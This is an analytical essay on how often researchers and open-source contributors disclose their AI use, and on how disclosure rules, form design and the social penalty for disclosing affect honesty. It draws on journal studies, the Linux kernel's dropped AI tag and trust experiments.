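The figure of 40 is rough. He and Bu divided the estimated share of AI text, which must have been about 17 percent, by the share of papers with a disclosure. Since many papers contain only some AI text, the number of papers involved could be much higher. But their sample probably contained unusually few disclosures. Only 4,513 of the full texts date from 2025, so the 0.43 percent represents fewer than 20 papers. Two thirds of all the full texts came from journals in which more than three quarters of the articles are free to read.

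Cokyasar thinks this explains why He and Bu found so few disclosures. His own random sample of engineering articles included paywalled ones, and 3.7 percent of those from 2025 disclosed AI help with the writing. Most of these disclosures were in articles published by Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript.

Journals that ask every author about AI use at submission also get higher figures than He and Bu's. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, found that authors declared AI use in 5.7 percent of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 medical journals. They contrast this with figures of 28 to 76 percent from earlier studies, but surveys of whether researchers use AI at all would give higher figures than the share of manuscripts it was used on, even if everyone were honest. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues,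 in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found declarations in 2.7 percent of 82,829 manuscripts at 13 JAMA Network journals.

| Work examined | Where authors declared AI use | Share declaring |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, early 2025 (He and Bu) | Published paper | 0.43% |
| Engineering outside Elsevier, 2025 (Cokyasar) | Published paper | 1.3% |
| Engineering at Elsevier, 2025 (Cokyasar) | Published paper, usually under its own heading | 7.0% |
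| JAMA Network, May 2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | Answer to a required question | 4.2% |
| BMJ Group, April to November 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Answer to a required question | 5.7% |

Fields and dates differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of asking. Still, it would be a mistake to treat declared use as a fixed trait of a profession. (At two computer-science conferences, 64 and 40 percent of papers carried a disclosure statement, according to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026).)

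Declarations to an editor may also never reach the reader. At JAMA Network Open, authors declared AI use in 4.1 percent of submissions, but Wolfrath and colleagues found an acknowledgment in only 0.2 percent of published articles. Their sample starts in 2022, before the journal began asking authors about AI use, and they counted only help with writing, so the true difference is smaller. An institution should still decide whether it is measuring declarations to editors or acknowledgments in published articles.

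People who declare AI use mostly mention its milder forms. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, an earlier abstract of the same study, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues report that 87 percent of the BMJ Group authors who disclosed AI use said they had used it to improve their writing. Gray cites an analysis of published disclosures in which about 80 percent mentioned proofreading or editing and 3.5 percent mentioned generating text. Yet in one survey, nearly as many researchers used chatbots for first drafts as for proofreading. The gap between use and disclosure is therefore probably widest for the uses editors most want to know about.

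### Judging a rule by its gap

He and Bu classified the AI policies of 5,114 journals and estimated the amount of AI text in 5.2 million abstracts from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy, and nearly all of those allowed AI if authors disclosed it. Their best-known result, which concerns AI use rather than disclosure, is that AI text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies.

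That is weak evidence against disclosure rules, because a rule that permits AI isn't supposed to reduce its use. If anything, the result suggests that the policies led few researchers to avoid AI needlessly. A better test is whether the policies produced more disclosures. Two thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy. That is about what we would expect if policies made no difference, assuming that those journals also supplied about 70 percent of the full texts.

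He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers in their study. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had previously had no policy. To measure a rule's effect properly, an institution needs the date the rule began and figures from before and after it.

In late 2023 the cancer journals studied by Evanko and Di Natale banned reviewers from using AI. The number of reviews the detector flagged fell in the last quarter of that year, then resumed its climb. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50 percent, but the counts they give are 46 and 34, a drop of 26 percent. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily produce that drop. The detector flagged 4.8 percent of reviews in 2024, so the ban didn't end the practice.

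The gap can also include papers that broke no rule, because many publishers exempt copy-editing from disclosure. Neither word counts nor detectors can reliably separate polishing from generation, as He and Bu acknowledge. Suppose authors used AI on 300 of a journal's 1,000 papers, 200 of them only for exempt copy-editing, and declared it on 20 papers, all among the other 100. The gap is 280 papers, but only 80 broke the rule. If the journal then dropped the exemption, violations would rise to 280 even if no one behaved differently.

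A large gap between AI use and its declaration explains why kernel reviewers could infer so little from a missing tag. Suppose AI helped with 12 percent of papers and one in 40 of those declared it. AI would still have helped with 11.7 percent of the papers with no declaration, nearly the same share as among all papers.

When AI use is growing quickly, the gap between use and declaration can widen even as people become more honest. If AI use rises from 10 to 50 percent of papers and declarations rise from 1 to 10 percent, the gap grows from 9 points to 40, but the share of users who declare doubles from a tenth to a fifth. An institution should track both the gap and the share of users who declare.

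Neither number shows why people stayed silent. He and Bu suggest the familiar reasons (ignorance of the rule, doubt about what it covers and fear of the reaction) and call the result a cautious approach. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, rejected that description, telling Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "I would describe it as a lie". He and Bu's data can't settle the disagreement, because they studied texts and didn't ask authors about their motives. An institution can get a partial answer from its own staff by asking in its anonymous survey whether they knew about the rule and whether they thought it covered what they had done.

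## Deciding whether to require disclosure and what it must say

An institution can ban AI, require people to disclose their use of it, invite them to disclose it, or ask only that whoever submits the work take responsibility for it. Open-source software projects have tried all four. They publish their rules and the contributions they receive, so researchers can compare the two.

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source code, and found AI policies in 245 of them. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel. Of these 281 policies, 83 percent permit or encourage AI-assisted code and 15 percent forbid it. Since the search found no written policy for most of the popular projects, and few of the policies it did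 find are bans, Posch's remark that most projects have banned or heavily curtailed LLM contributions looks wrong about bans, at least among popular projects. Disclosure is mandatory under 49 percent of the policies, explicitly unnecessary under 5 percent and not mentioned in the rest.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, earlier found that 51 percent of 118 policies required disclosure. The later study extends the earlier one, so the two figures aren't independent. The 51 percent may also be slightly too high, since it includes Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, whose policy only encourages disclosure.

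### What each option asks of people

The Zig programming language accepts no LLM-generated code or prose. The maintainers of Immich, a photo manager, ask contributors not to submit LLM-generated changes because such code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth. Under a ban, declaring AI use gets the whole contribution rejected, so hardly anyone will declare it. Contributors either work without AI or hide that they used it, and the maintainers can't tell which. A ban also gets harder to sustain as AI improves, because people have more to gain from breaking it.

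Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose all AI use, name the tool and describe how much it helped. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, also requires disclosure and promises no penalty for using AI, but its maintainers will reject a pull request (a proposed change) if they merely suspect undeclared use. That makes concealment riskier, but it also puts at risk contributors who used no AI but whose code looks as if they had.

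The Python language project says disclosure of AI use is "appreciated, while not required". Contributors who expect no harm from disclosing can do so, and the rest can stay silent without breaking a rule, so nobody has to lie. But reviewers learn almost nothing from a contributor's silence.

The database project ClickHouse treats AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard, and holds contributors to the quality of what they submit. Requests, a widely used Python library, also allows LLMs but goes further by requiring contributors to remove any LLM co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". The maintainers presumably don't want contributors to share the blame with a machine. But some coding tools add these tags by default, so the rule makes honest contributors delete an existing record of AI use.

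| Rule | What an honest AI user does | What the institution has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Works without AI | Any AI use |
| Required disclosure | Declares it | Undeclared AI use |
| Optional disclosure | Declares it or stays silent | Nothing |
| Responsibility only | Checks the work and answers for it | Bad work |

The main attraction of a responsibility rule is that bad work is usually easier to detect than AI use. A reviewer can run the code or ask the contributor to explain a line of it, but the contributor can paste the question into a chatbot. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) reports that one maintainer described the job as talking to an AI tool through GitHub's interface. Such exchanges may be why 28 percent of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied forbid AI in comments and discussions, nearly twice the share that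 forbid it in code.

A responsibility rule also has little effect on people who have no reputation in the project and don't plan to come back, and it doesn't help readers who can't easily check the work. A client can't easily redo a consultant's market analysis, so knowing that a chatbot chose the comparison companies would be useful even if the consultant takes full responsibility for the report.

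### How often contributors disclose AI use

Li and colleagues searched for AI disclosures in the 2026 pull requests of 11 quantum-computing projects and 8 other scientific Python projects. Contributors disclosed AI use in 0.43 percent of pull requests at the median quantum project and 4.56 percent at the median project in the other group. In a survey of the quantum software community, 715 of the 917 people who answered the question said they used AI for quantum tasks. Those tasks include reading papers, so the survey result isn't directly comparable to the disclosure rates, but it's hard to believe that contributors used AI in fewer than one pull request in 200.

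All eight of the other projects ask about AI in the form GitHub shows to anyone opening a pull request, but only three of the 11 quantum projects do. This comparison doesn't show that asking caused the tenfold difference in disclosure rates, because the groups differ in many other ways and the rates vary more within each group than between them. Even in the group where every project asks, the median disclosure rate is below 5 percent.

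A single person can also account for most of a project's disclosures. In one project, half of the commits (recorded changes) made in 2026 carried a disclosure, but one maintainer had written 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosing commits. A project that wants to know whether its rule works should therefore count how many people disclose AI use as well as how many changes carry a disclosure.

### Why Linux dropped its tag

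In July 2025, the developer David Alan Gilbert proposed in *[RFC PATCH] docs* that Linux contributors disclose automatically generated code in the commit message, the permanent note attached to each change. Someone replied that naming a tool doesn't tell a reviewer how the contributor used it, and that any such information belonged in the cover letter. The maintainers agreed on disclosure at their summit later that year. The developer Sasha Levin promised to document the rules but didn't commit to enforcing them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

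By July 2026, about 5 percent of the commits in a new test release carried the tag. Corbet argued that the project should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it, because "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful". In a discussion that month, Laurent Pinchart quoted Lorenzo Stoakes's objection that people break every rule the kernel has, and nobody proposes dropping them all. Greg Kroah-Hartman also wanted to keep the tag, which he said was already useful for many patches in his part of the kernel. He said he could ask anyone he suspected of leaving it out, and "if they lie, well, that's on them".

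Linux Stans reported that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the next development cycle, or about 10 percent, carried the tag. Compliance may therefore have been improving when the maintainers abandoned the rule, although AI use could have grown just as fast. About 30 of them met in Prague on October 8 and agreed to drop the tag. According to Linuxiac, Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind by then and supported its removal.

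Corbet, who covered the summit for LWN, wrote that maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created", in a passage that LPAR quotes. They had only suggested moving this information from the permanent history to the cover letter, much as the reply to Gilbert had done 15 months earlier. Many readers will have learned of the decision from headlines that leave out this half of what the maintainers agreed, such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). As someone pointed out in the July discussion, a separate kernel document on generated content also includes a request that contributors disclose their use of code-generation tools. The October change did not alter that document.

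The Linux kernel project therefore still asks for disclosure, but without a standard format, a permanent record or any enforcement. Disclosure can also still put honest contributors at a disadvantage, because the kernel's guidance lets maintainers demand extra testing of tool-assisted patches, give them lower priority or reject them without a detailed review, according to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*.

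### Torvalds's reasons and his critics

Torvalds cares whether contributors understand their code, and he doesn't think their choice of tools shows whether they do. In January he had also argued that documentation would never stop AI slop (low-quality work mass-produced with AI), because the people who send it don't label it. When Pinchart asked for some other way to set expectations about AI, Torvalds sarcastically told him to stop using compilers and write his patches in assembler, the language that compilers spare programmers from writing. He added that the kernel project wouldn't make "stupid rules" against using tools for particular purposes.

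This is a reasonable argument against a ban, but Pinchart was asking for disclosure, which doesn't stop anyone from using a tool. The comparison with compilers is also weak, because a reviewer reads the code a person gave the compiler and can mostly ignore the compiler's output, but has to read an LLM's output. Torvalds's January argument is much better. If the people who send slop never use the tag, it mostly directs extra scrutiny at honest people.

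Critics of the decision worry about tracing faults and infringing copyright. LPAR's complaint about tracing faults is partly right. A cover letter stays in the mailing list's archive, but someone who finds a faulty line years later has to track down the right email. Critics worry about infringement partly because LLMs sometimes reproduce code from their training data almost word for word, as Hora and colleagues note.

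LPAR also argues that dropping the tag threatens the kernel's licence, the GPL, which requires companies that distribute modified versions of Linux to share their source code. The licence relies on copyright, which purely AI-generated material doesn't get in the United States. LPAR reasons that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux people wrote, nobody can enforce the licence, and companies could keep their source code private. This seems exaggerated, because human contributions keep their copyright and much of the kernel predates chatbots. The tag would have been poor evidence anyway, since most contributors who used AI apparently left it out.

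At the summit, Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. When most people use AI, a tag for work done without it is more informative. But it would also give contributors a reason to lie. Suppose people wrote 10 percent of the 18,533 changes without AI and tagged half of those, or about 930. If contributors falsely tagged just 5 percent of the AI-assisted changes, they would add about 830 more tags, and nearly half of all the tags would be false.

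### What authors write when a conference asks

In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, published in August 2026, Arati Mohapatra and Danish Pruthi studied the wording of disclosures. They first asked 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use in each of 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). They then used an AI model to find and classify the disclosures in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference. The model found disclosures in 64 percent of the ICLR papers and 40 percent of the EMNLP papers.

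| Task | Necessity of disclosure (1 to 5) | Share of ICLR disclosures mentioning it | Share of EMNLP disclosures mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly declare the AI uses that their colleagues care least about, but this doesn't prove that they hide the others. Most papers involve editing and few involve synthetic data, so we would expect a similar pattern even if everyone were honest. We can't tell how much AI use goes undeclared without an estimate of how many authors used AI for each task.

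The mismatch in what the statements contain is harder to explain away. Of the researchers surveyed, 71 percent wanted authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but only 23 percent of ICLR disclosures and 2 percent of EMNLP disclosures did so. Another 62 percent wanted to know how people had overseen the AI. Meanwhile, almost half of the ICLR disclosures listed tasks that the authors had not used AI for, which was the detail that respondents wanted least. (A sentence accepting responsibility is easy to add, though, and adding it to every paper wouldn't make anyone check more carefully.)

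Mohapatra and Pruthi also found one disclosure repeated word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. They ruled out shared authors as the explanation, and an AI detector flagged the text as machine-written. Apparently, many authors had a chatbot write the disclosure. It says that an LLM polished the language but didn't help with the ideas or methods, and that the authors take full responsibility. It contains everything that most of the surveyed researchers asked for. It may be true of most of the 95 papers, since polishing is by far the most common use that authors declare. But readers can't learn anything from it about a particular paper.

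Institutions sometimes encourage boilerplate disclosures by supplying the text. None of the four main computing societies specifies which details a disclosure must contain. The ACM, whose policy 21 of 65 leading conferences quote or refer to, gives an example disclosure in which ChatGPT generated "sections of this Work, including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author could paste that into any paper without telling readers which parts ChatGPT generated.

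### Why the conferences can't be compared directly with journals

A disclosure rate of 64 percent is hundreds of times the 0.1 percent that He and Bu found in journals, but we can't conclude from this that ICLR's wording or its separate section for disclosures made authors that much more honest.

Computer scientists tend to be more open about AI than researchers in many other fields. The ICLR papers are also more recent than most of He and Bu's, which date back to 2023, when fewer researchers used AI. He and Bu looked only for AI help with writing, while Mohapatra and Pruthi included help with any research task. Their ICLR sample also covers all submissions, including rejected ones, whereas a journal's published papers may omit what authors told the editor. ICLR had also threatened sanctions for undisclosed AI use.

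Comparing the two conferences doesn't isolate the effect of form design either. ICLR encouraged authors to write a separate section, while EMNLP let them disclose AI use in the paper or in a submission checklist. The gap between 64 and 40 percent could come from this difference, from comparing submissions with accepted papers, or from the sanctions. An institution could test the effect of form design by randomly assigning half its authors to each version of a form, which would take little effort.

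### Deciding which uses count

Many projects leave contributors to guess how much AI use requires disclosure. Hora and Robbes found policies that apply when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of a contribution, or helped "meaningfully". Under such a rule, an anxious contributor may disclose autocomplete while a more relaxed one doesn't mention that AI wrote a whole file. If the project later accuses the second contributor of concealment, they can reasonably argue that the rule didn't clearly require disclosure.

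A rule that requires people to disclose any AI use is clear, but when nearly everyone uses AI, nearly everyone has to say yes. Suppose a consulting firm's staff used AI on 180 of its 200 reports. In 30 of those, AI did the analysis, which is what worries the firm. A senior partner has time to read 40 reports closely. If the form asks only whether the author used AI and everyone answers honestly, the partner has to pick 40 of the 180 at random and will catch about 7 of the 30.

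Now suppose the form asks whether AI did any of the analysis, and only half of the 30 authors admit it. The partner reads those 15 reports and picks another 25 from the remaining 185, which will catch about 2 more, for a total of 17. A specific question that half the relevant people answer dishonestly is therefore much more useful here than a vague one that everyone answers honestly.

Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest using their survey to set disclosure requirements by task. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that score at least 3.5, recommended for those between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional for the rest. Only three tasks would require it: generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. Coding and drafting parts of a paper would be among the 13 tasks for which it is recommended. They advise each conference to repeat the survey with its own community, which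 seems wise, since their 109 respondents disagreed a lot and came mostly through the researchers' own networks and mailing lists.

A list of tasks can't show how much the person contributed. When the survey described the AI as doing most of the work with loose supervision, ratings rose by about 0.5 points on average. When the author did most of the work and checked the AI closely, ratings fell by about 0.4. That difference of 0.9 is nearly as large as the gap between proposing hypotheses (3.54) and finding relevant literature (2.46). The form should ask for something a reader could check, such as which tests the contributor ran or which citations the author opened, because almost everyone will say they supervised the AI closely.

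A narrow threshold that counts only serious uses also makes anyone who discloses stand out, which may harm them more than ticking a box that everyone ticks. Listing minor uses as separate boxes on the same form avoids this and lets the reader ignore them.

Institutions should expect to change their thresholds. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated AI policy files. Although 84 dated from 2026, maintainers had already revised about half of the 92, often to clarify the disclosure rules.

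### Making everyone answer

Silence is ambiguous when only people who used AI have to write something. A required question that allows "no" as an answer removes most of this ambiguity. Everyone who submits work will have seen the rule, and anyone who hides AI use has to make a false statement. Some people who would leave out a disclosure will hesitate to lie, and the institution can more easily show that those who do lie broke the rule.

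The form on a GitHub pull request doesn't force an answer in this way, because it is usually text in an editable box that contributors can delete or leave blank. This may partly explain why the projects studied by Li and colleagues got so few disclosures despite asking for them. But requiring an answer doesn't solve the problem either, since only about 4 to 6 percent of authors declare AI use at medical journals that require one.

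Mohapatra and Pruthi's suggested template has authors list the mandatory tasks they used AI for, those they didn't, and those that don't apply to the paper. This brings back the statements of non-use that their respondents cared least about. Including them is still a good idea for the few mandatory tasks, because readers then know that the author considered each one. Mohapatra and Pruthi also recommend putting the same questions in the submission form, where reviewers can see the answers. Separate boxes would probably be better than a paragraph with blanks, because authors can easily copy a paragraph from each other.

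### Choosing the fields

Of the details that open-source policies ask for, 46 percent are a general description of AI use, 33 percent the tool's name, 13 percent the extent of use and 7 percent the model version. By Hora and colleagues' counts, at least 24 of the 137 policies that require disclosure don't specify what to disclose. The details worth asking for depend on how the institution will use the answers.

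| Purpose | What to ask | Where to keep the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how closely to check | Which parts AI produced and what the person checked | With the submission |
| Tracing a later fault or copyright problem | The tool, its version and the affected files or passages | Permanently attached to the work |
| Counting AI use | A yes or no from everyone | In the institution's own records |

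Kernel reviewers saw little value in the tool and model version that the tag originally named. Christian Brauner, whose patch Corbet circulated, thought model names gave software companies free advertising and added almost no useful information. Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public. Fewer than half of the researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey wanted the model's name disclosed. An institution that doesn't intend to trace faults can safely leave the model's name out.

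Kernel developers also disagreed about free text. In reply to Kroah-Hartman, one developer preferred the cover letter because it leaves room to explain how the contributor used the LLM. Another thought a standard tag was "much much clearer and easier". A form can include both, with a few fixed boxes that everyone has to answer and a free-text line that appears only when someone ticks a box for a serious use. Most people will then have nothing to write, so they'll have no reason to paste in a stock paragraph.

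### Letting the tool write the record

Contributors don't have to remember a disclosure rule if their software follows it automatically. Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, wrote the kernel's AI guidance partly so that coding assistants could read and follow it. Some coding tools already add a co-author line by default, and Apache Kafka, a data-streaming project, accepts that line as disclosure. A maintainer who used such a tool all year could easily produce a thousand disclosures without deciding each time to be honest.

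Automatic records work better for contributors who don't know they should disclose AI use than for those who deliberately hide it. Anyone can delete the co-author line that a tool adds, although they then can't claim they forgot to disclose. If someone copies code from a chatbot in a browser, the project gets no record. A co-author line also doesn't show how much the tool wrote or whether anyone checked the code. It makes sense for the tool to record what it did and for the person to add what they checked.

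An employer can do more, because it often supplies the tool. If the consulting firm's chatbot recorded that it had drafted pages 3 to 9 of a report, the analyst wouldn't have to decide whether that was "substantial". The record should leave out the conversation, which might contain a client's confidential data. But if the firm holds recorded AI use against its staff, some will switch to personal accounts it can't see. That would be worse than an unlabelled report, because the client's data would leave the firm too.

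## Reducing what honest disclosure costs the discloser

Staff who expect a manager to hold declared AI use against them will find ways around even a well-designed form, so the rule's designer also has to reduce D, the loss from honest disclosure. Researchers have measured parts of D by showing people the same work, or the same worker, and telling only some of them that AI was involved.

### How much people lose

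In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 participants consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in people who didn't. Ober gives three of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 percent less when the designer did.

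Percentage differences in trust ratings are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale starts. A 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, reports the underlying scores for an experiment in which 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing one of their colleagues. Those who saw a disclosure that he had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 from the others. That is 15 percent lower, or 24 percent lower if the scale starts at 1 and we measure from there. The gap is 0.46 standard deviations, so if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the disclosure would trust the director less about 63 percent of the time. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations, although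 a second experiment found the same pattern.

Schilke and Reimann think disclosure costs people legitimacy, meaning others no longer see their conduct as proper for the setting. People expect a human to do this sort of work, and disclosure draws attention to the departure. In the follow-up, participants who saw the disclosure rated the director's working practices as less typical and the director himself as less committed to his job and less authentic. The data fit a sequence in which people first notice something unusual and then doubt the person's effort and sincerity. But the experiment measured these impressions without varying them separately, so it can't show that one caused another.

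If the sequence is right, D should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, but the evidence is mixed. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people, who correctly expected others to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work. In a hiring task described on their earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), people who didn't use AI hired AI users at a lower rate, which suggests the penalty will fade as more evaluators take up AI. Yet Schilke and Reimann say in EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work* that evaluators who used AI often penalised it as much as anyone, and that only a favourable attitude to technology or a belief that AI is accurate softened the reaction.

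Nor can an institution count on younger evaluators. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people looked at advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who stated that they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who stated that they never did, and younger participants reacted more strongly. (A doctor who says nothing about AI might fall somewhere in between, so this comparison may overstate what disclosure costs.)

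D also differs between people who do the same work. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical computer code. When reviewers believed an engineer had used AI, they rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the reduction was larger for women and older workers. A single penalty for concealment will therefore be enough to keep some of a firm's staff honest but too low for others.

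A good reputation doesn't seem to protect people either. Joel Carnevale of Florida International University and his colleagues played participants a piece of music credited to either the film composer Hans Zimmer or a first-year student. They report in FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* that both lost reputation when participants learned that the composer had worked with AI. Zimmer can presumably absorb the loss more easily, but a senior partner's record may not protect her from a similar loss.

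None of these figures converts directly into days' pay. Most of the evaluators were also judging strangers on very little information. A manager who has read an analyst's work for five years has much more to go on than a one-sentence disclosure of ChatGPT use, and Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that the effect may differ in established relationships.

### How much worse it is to get caught

Some of the same experiments measured R, the additional loss from exposure. *The transparency dilemma* found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found a similar pattern in a 1,500-person experiment on public health messages. Disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible and reduced the information readers retained by 17 percent, but the institution kept its credibility. When readers learned about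 the AI afterwards, they trusted the source much less.

Schilke and Reimann conclude in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy". Whether it is better depends on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 5 percent and there is no formal penalty, R would have to be 19 times D for disclosure to be the better choice, and nothing in these experiments suggests a difference of that size.

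### When disclosure does little harm

Some experiments found no penalty. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research paper abstracts to 69 readers with machine-learning knowledge. Some abstracts were written by the papers' authors, some were written by the authors and edited by an LLM, and some were written by an LLM from the full paper. One group of readers was told which kind they were reading, and the other had to guess. Both groups then rated their trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

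| Abstract | Average trust, source stated | Average trust, readers guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the authors | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Edited by an LLM | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by an LLM | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Readers who knew the source trusted the edited abstracts about as much as the human ones. When they later saw all three versions side by side, 55 percent preferred the edited one. These results seem encouraging for disclosure, but they have two limits. The right-hand column doesn't show how readers react when an author stays silent about AI use, because those readers were asked to guess whether a machine wrote the abstract. Being asked may have made them wary, as even human-written abstracts gained 0.40 from a label. The editing also changed the text, so a clearer abstract may have made up for any dislike of the label.

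Another explanation for the mixed results is that people may accept the work and still think less of the person. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested labels on 1,601 Americans and reported the result in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. McGuire, in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, measured opinions of both the work and its creator. People rated creative work about the same whether its creator had collaborated with AI or with another person, but judged the creator who used AI more harshly, partly because they thought the creator had put in less effort. If this is generally true, D should be smaller in anonymous peer review than in an annual appraisal.

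*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that readers rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had helped with it. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes experiments in which labelling a news story "AI-generated" lowered trust by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. A label that lowers trust in both hurts the honest discloser without helping the reader much.

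The kind of task probably explains some of the remaining difference. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research finding that people object much more to AI in tasks that express care for someone than in practical ones such as writing code or organising schedules. The warehouse director's dismissal letter is close to the worst case, and editing a technical abstract for readers who all use LLMs themselves is close to the best. But practical work isn't free of D, since even code carried a 9 percent penalty in the experiment by Acar and colleagues.

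### Why staying silent is so cheap

Concealing AI use benefits someone only if readers take silence to mean there was nothing to disclose, and in theory they shouldn't. Suppose chatbots wrote 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of five analysts' reports, and each analyst can either prove her figure or say nothing. If their manager assumes that silent analysts used the average amount, 50 percent, the two below that figure do better to disclose. The average among the remaining three is then 75 percent, so the analyst at 50 discloses too. That leaves two analysts with an average of 87.5 percent, so the one at 75 also discloses. Only the analyst at 100 percent stays silent, and the manager can infer her figure from her silence.

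The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981. A VoxEU column lists both articles and advises policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence".

Customers apparently need the help. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game in which one player chose whether to show private information to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information because they expected to get away with it, and on average they were right. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. AI disclosure seems to work the same way. In *The disclosure dilemma*, readers of professional-quality messages didn't suspect AI when nobody mentioned it.

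The theory also assumes that people can prove what they disclose. An analyst can't easily prove that she didn't use a chatbot, and a false "none" on a form looks the same as a true one. So a manager has to be somewhat suspicious of everyone who doesn't declare AI use, including those who answered "none".

We can add this suspicion to the honesty condition. Let S be what an analyst loses through suspicion when she declares nothing and nobody catches her. Concealment then costs (1 − q)S + q(D + F + R), and honesty pays when

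F + R > (D − S)(1 − q)/q.

With D at 10 days' pay and q at 0.05, the threshold is 190 days' pay when S is zero, 114 when S is 4, and 38 when S is 8. Adding a day's pay to her cost of staying silent lowers the necessary penalty as much as taking a day's pay off her cost of honesty.

Suppose an LLM helped with 90 percent of Linux kernel changes, in line with the maintainer's guess, and contributors tagged 10 percent. About 89 percent of the untagged changes would then involve an LLM, so a reviewer who marked down tagged patches and treated the others as human work would be making a mistake. If reviewers marked down untagged work in proportion to that share, S would be 8.9 and the threshold would drop from 190 to about 21.

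However, S also falls on people who used no AI. Asking evaluators to identify them doesn't help. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, the readers who had to guess suspected AI in 18 of 32 human-written abstracts and in 35 of the 66 that an LLM had written or edited, a slightly higher rate for the human-written ones. It's better to give evaluators the overall rate and discourage them from guessing about individuals. Jin and colleagues' results suggest doing this repeatedly, for instance by telling managers after each audit how many undeclared reports turned out to involve AI. It's uncertain how well this would work for AI disclosure, since *The transparency dilemma* found that disclosers lost trust whether or not people already knew AI was involved.

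### Changing the wording

The easiest remedy to try is softer wording in the disclosure. Schilke and Reimann tested disclosures saying that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed the AI's output, and trust fell every time. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports that the penalty for creative writing also persisted despite several attempts to reduce it based on earlier research.

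Schilke and Reimann's follow-up suggests that disclosers could signal their effort and show that the work is their own, but it didn't test this. Saying that a human reviewed the output already does some of that, and it didn't prevent the loss of trust. Asking disclosers what they checked still helps reviewers, but institutions shouldn't expect the answer to make up for that loss.

### Keeping the declaration from the evaluator

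An institution can send the declaration to someone who doesn't judge the person who made it, such as an editor or an auditor. Aviation safety programmes similarly separate pilots' confidential reports from discipline.

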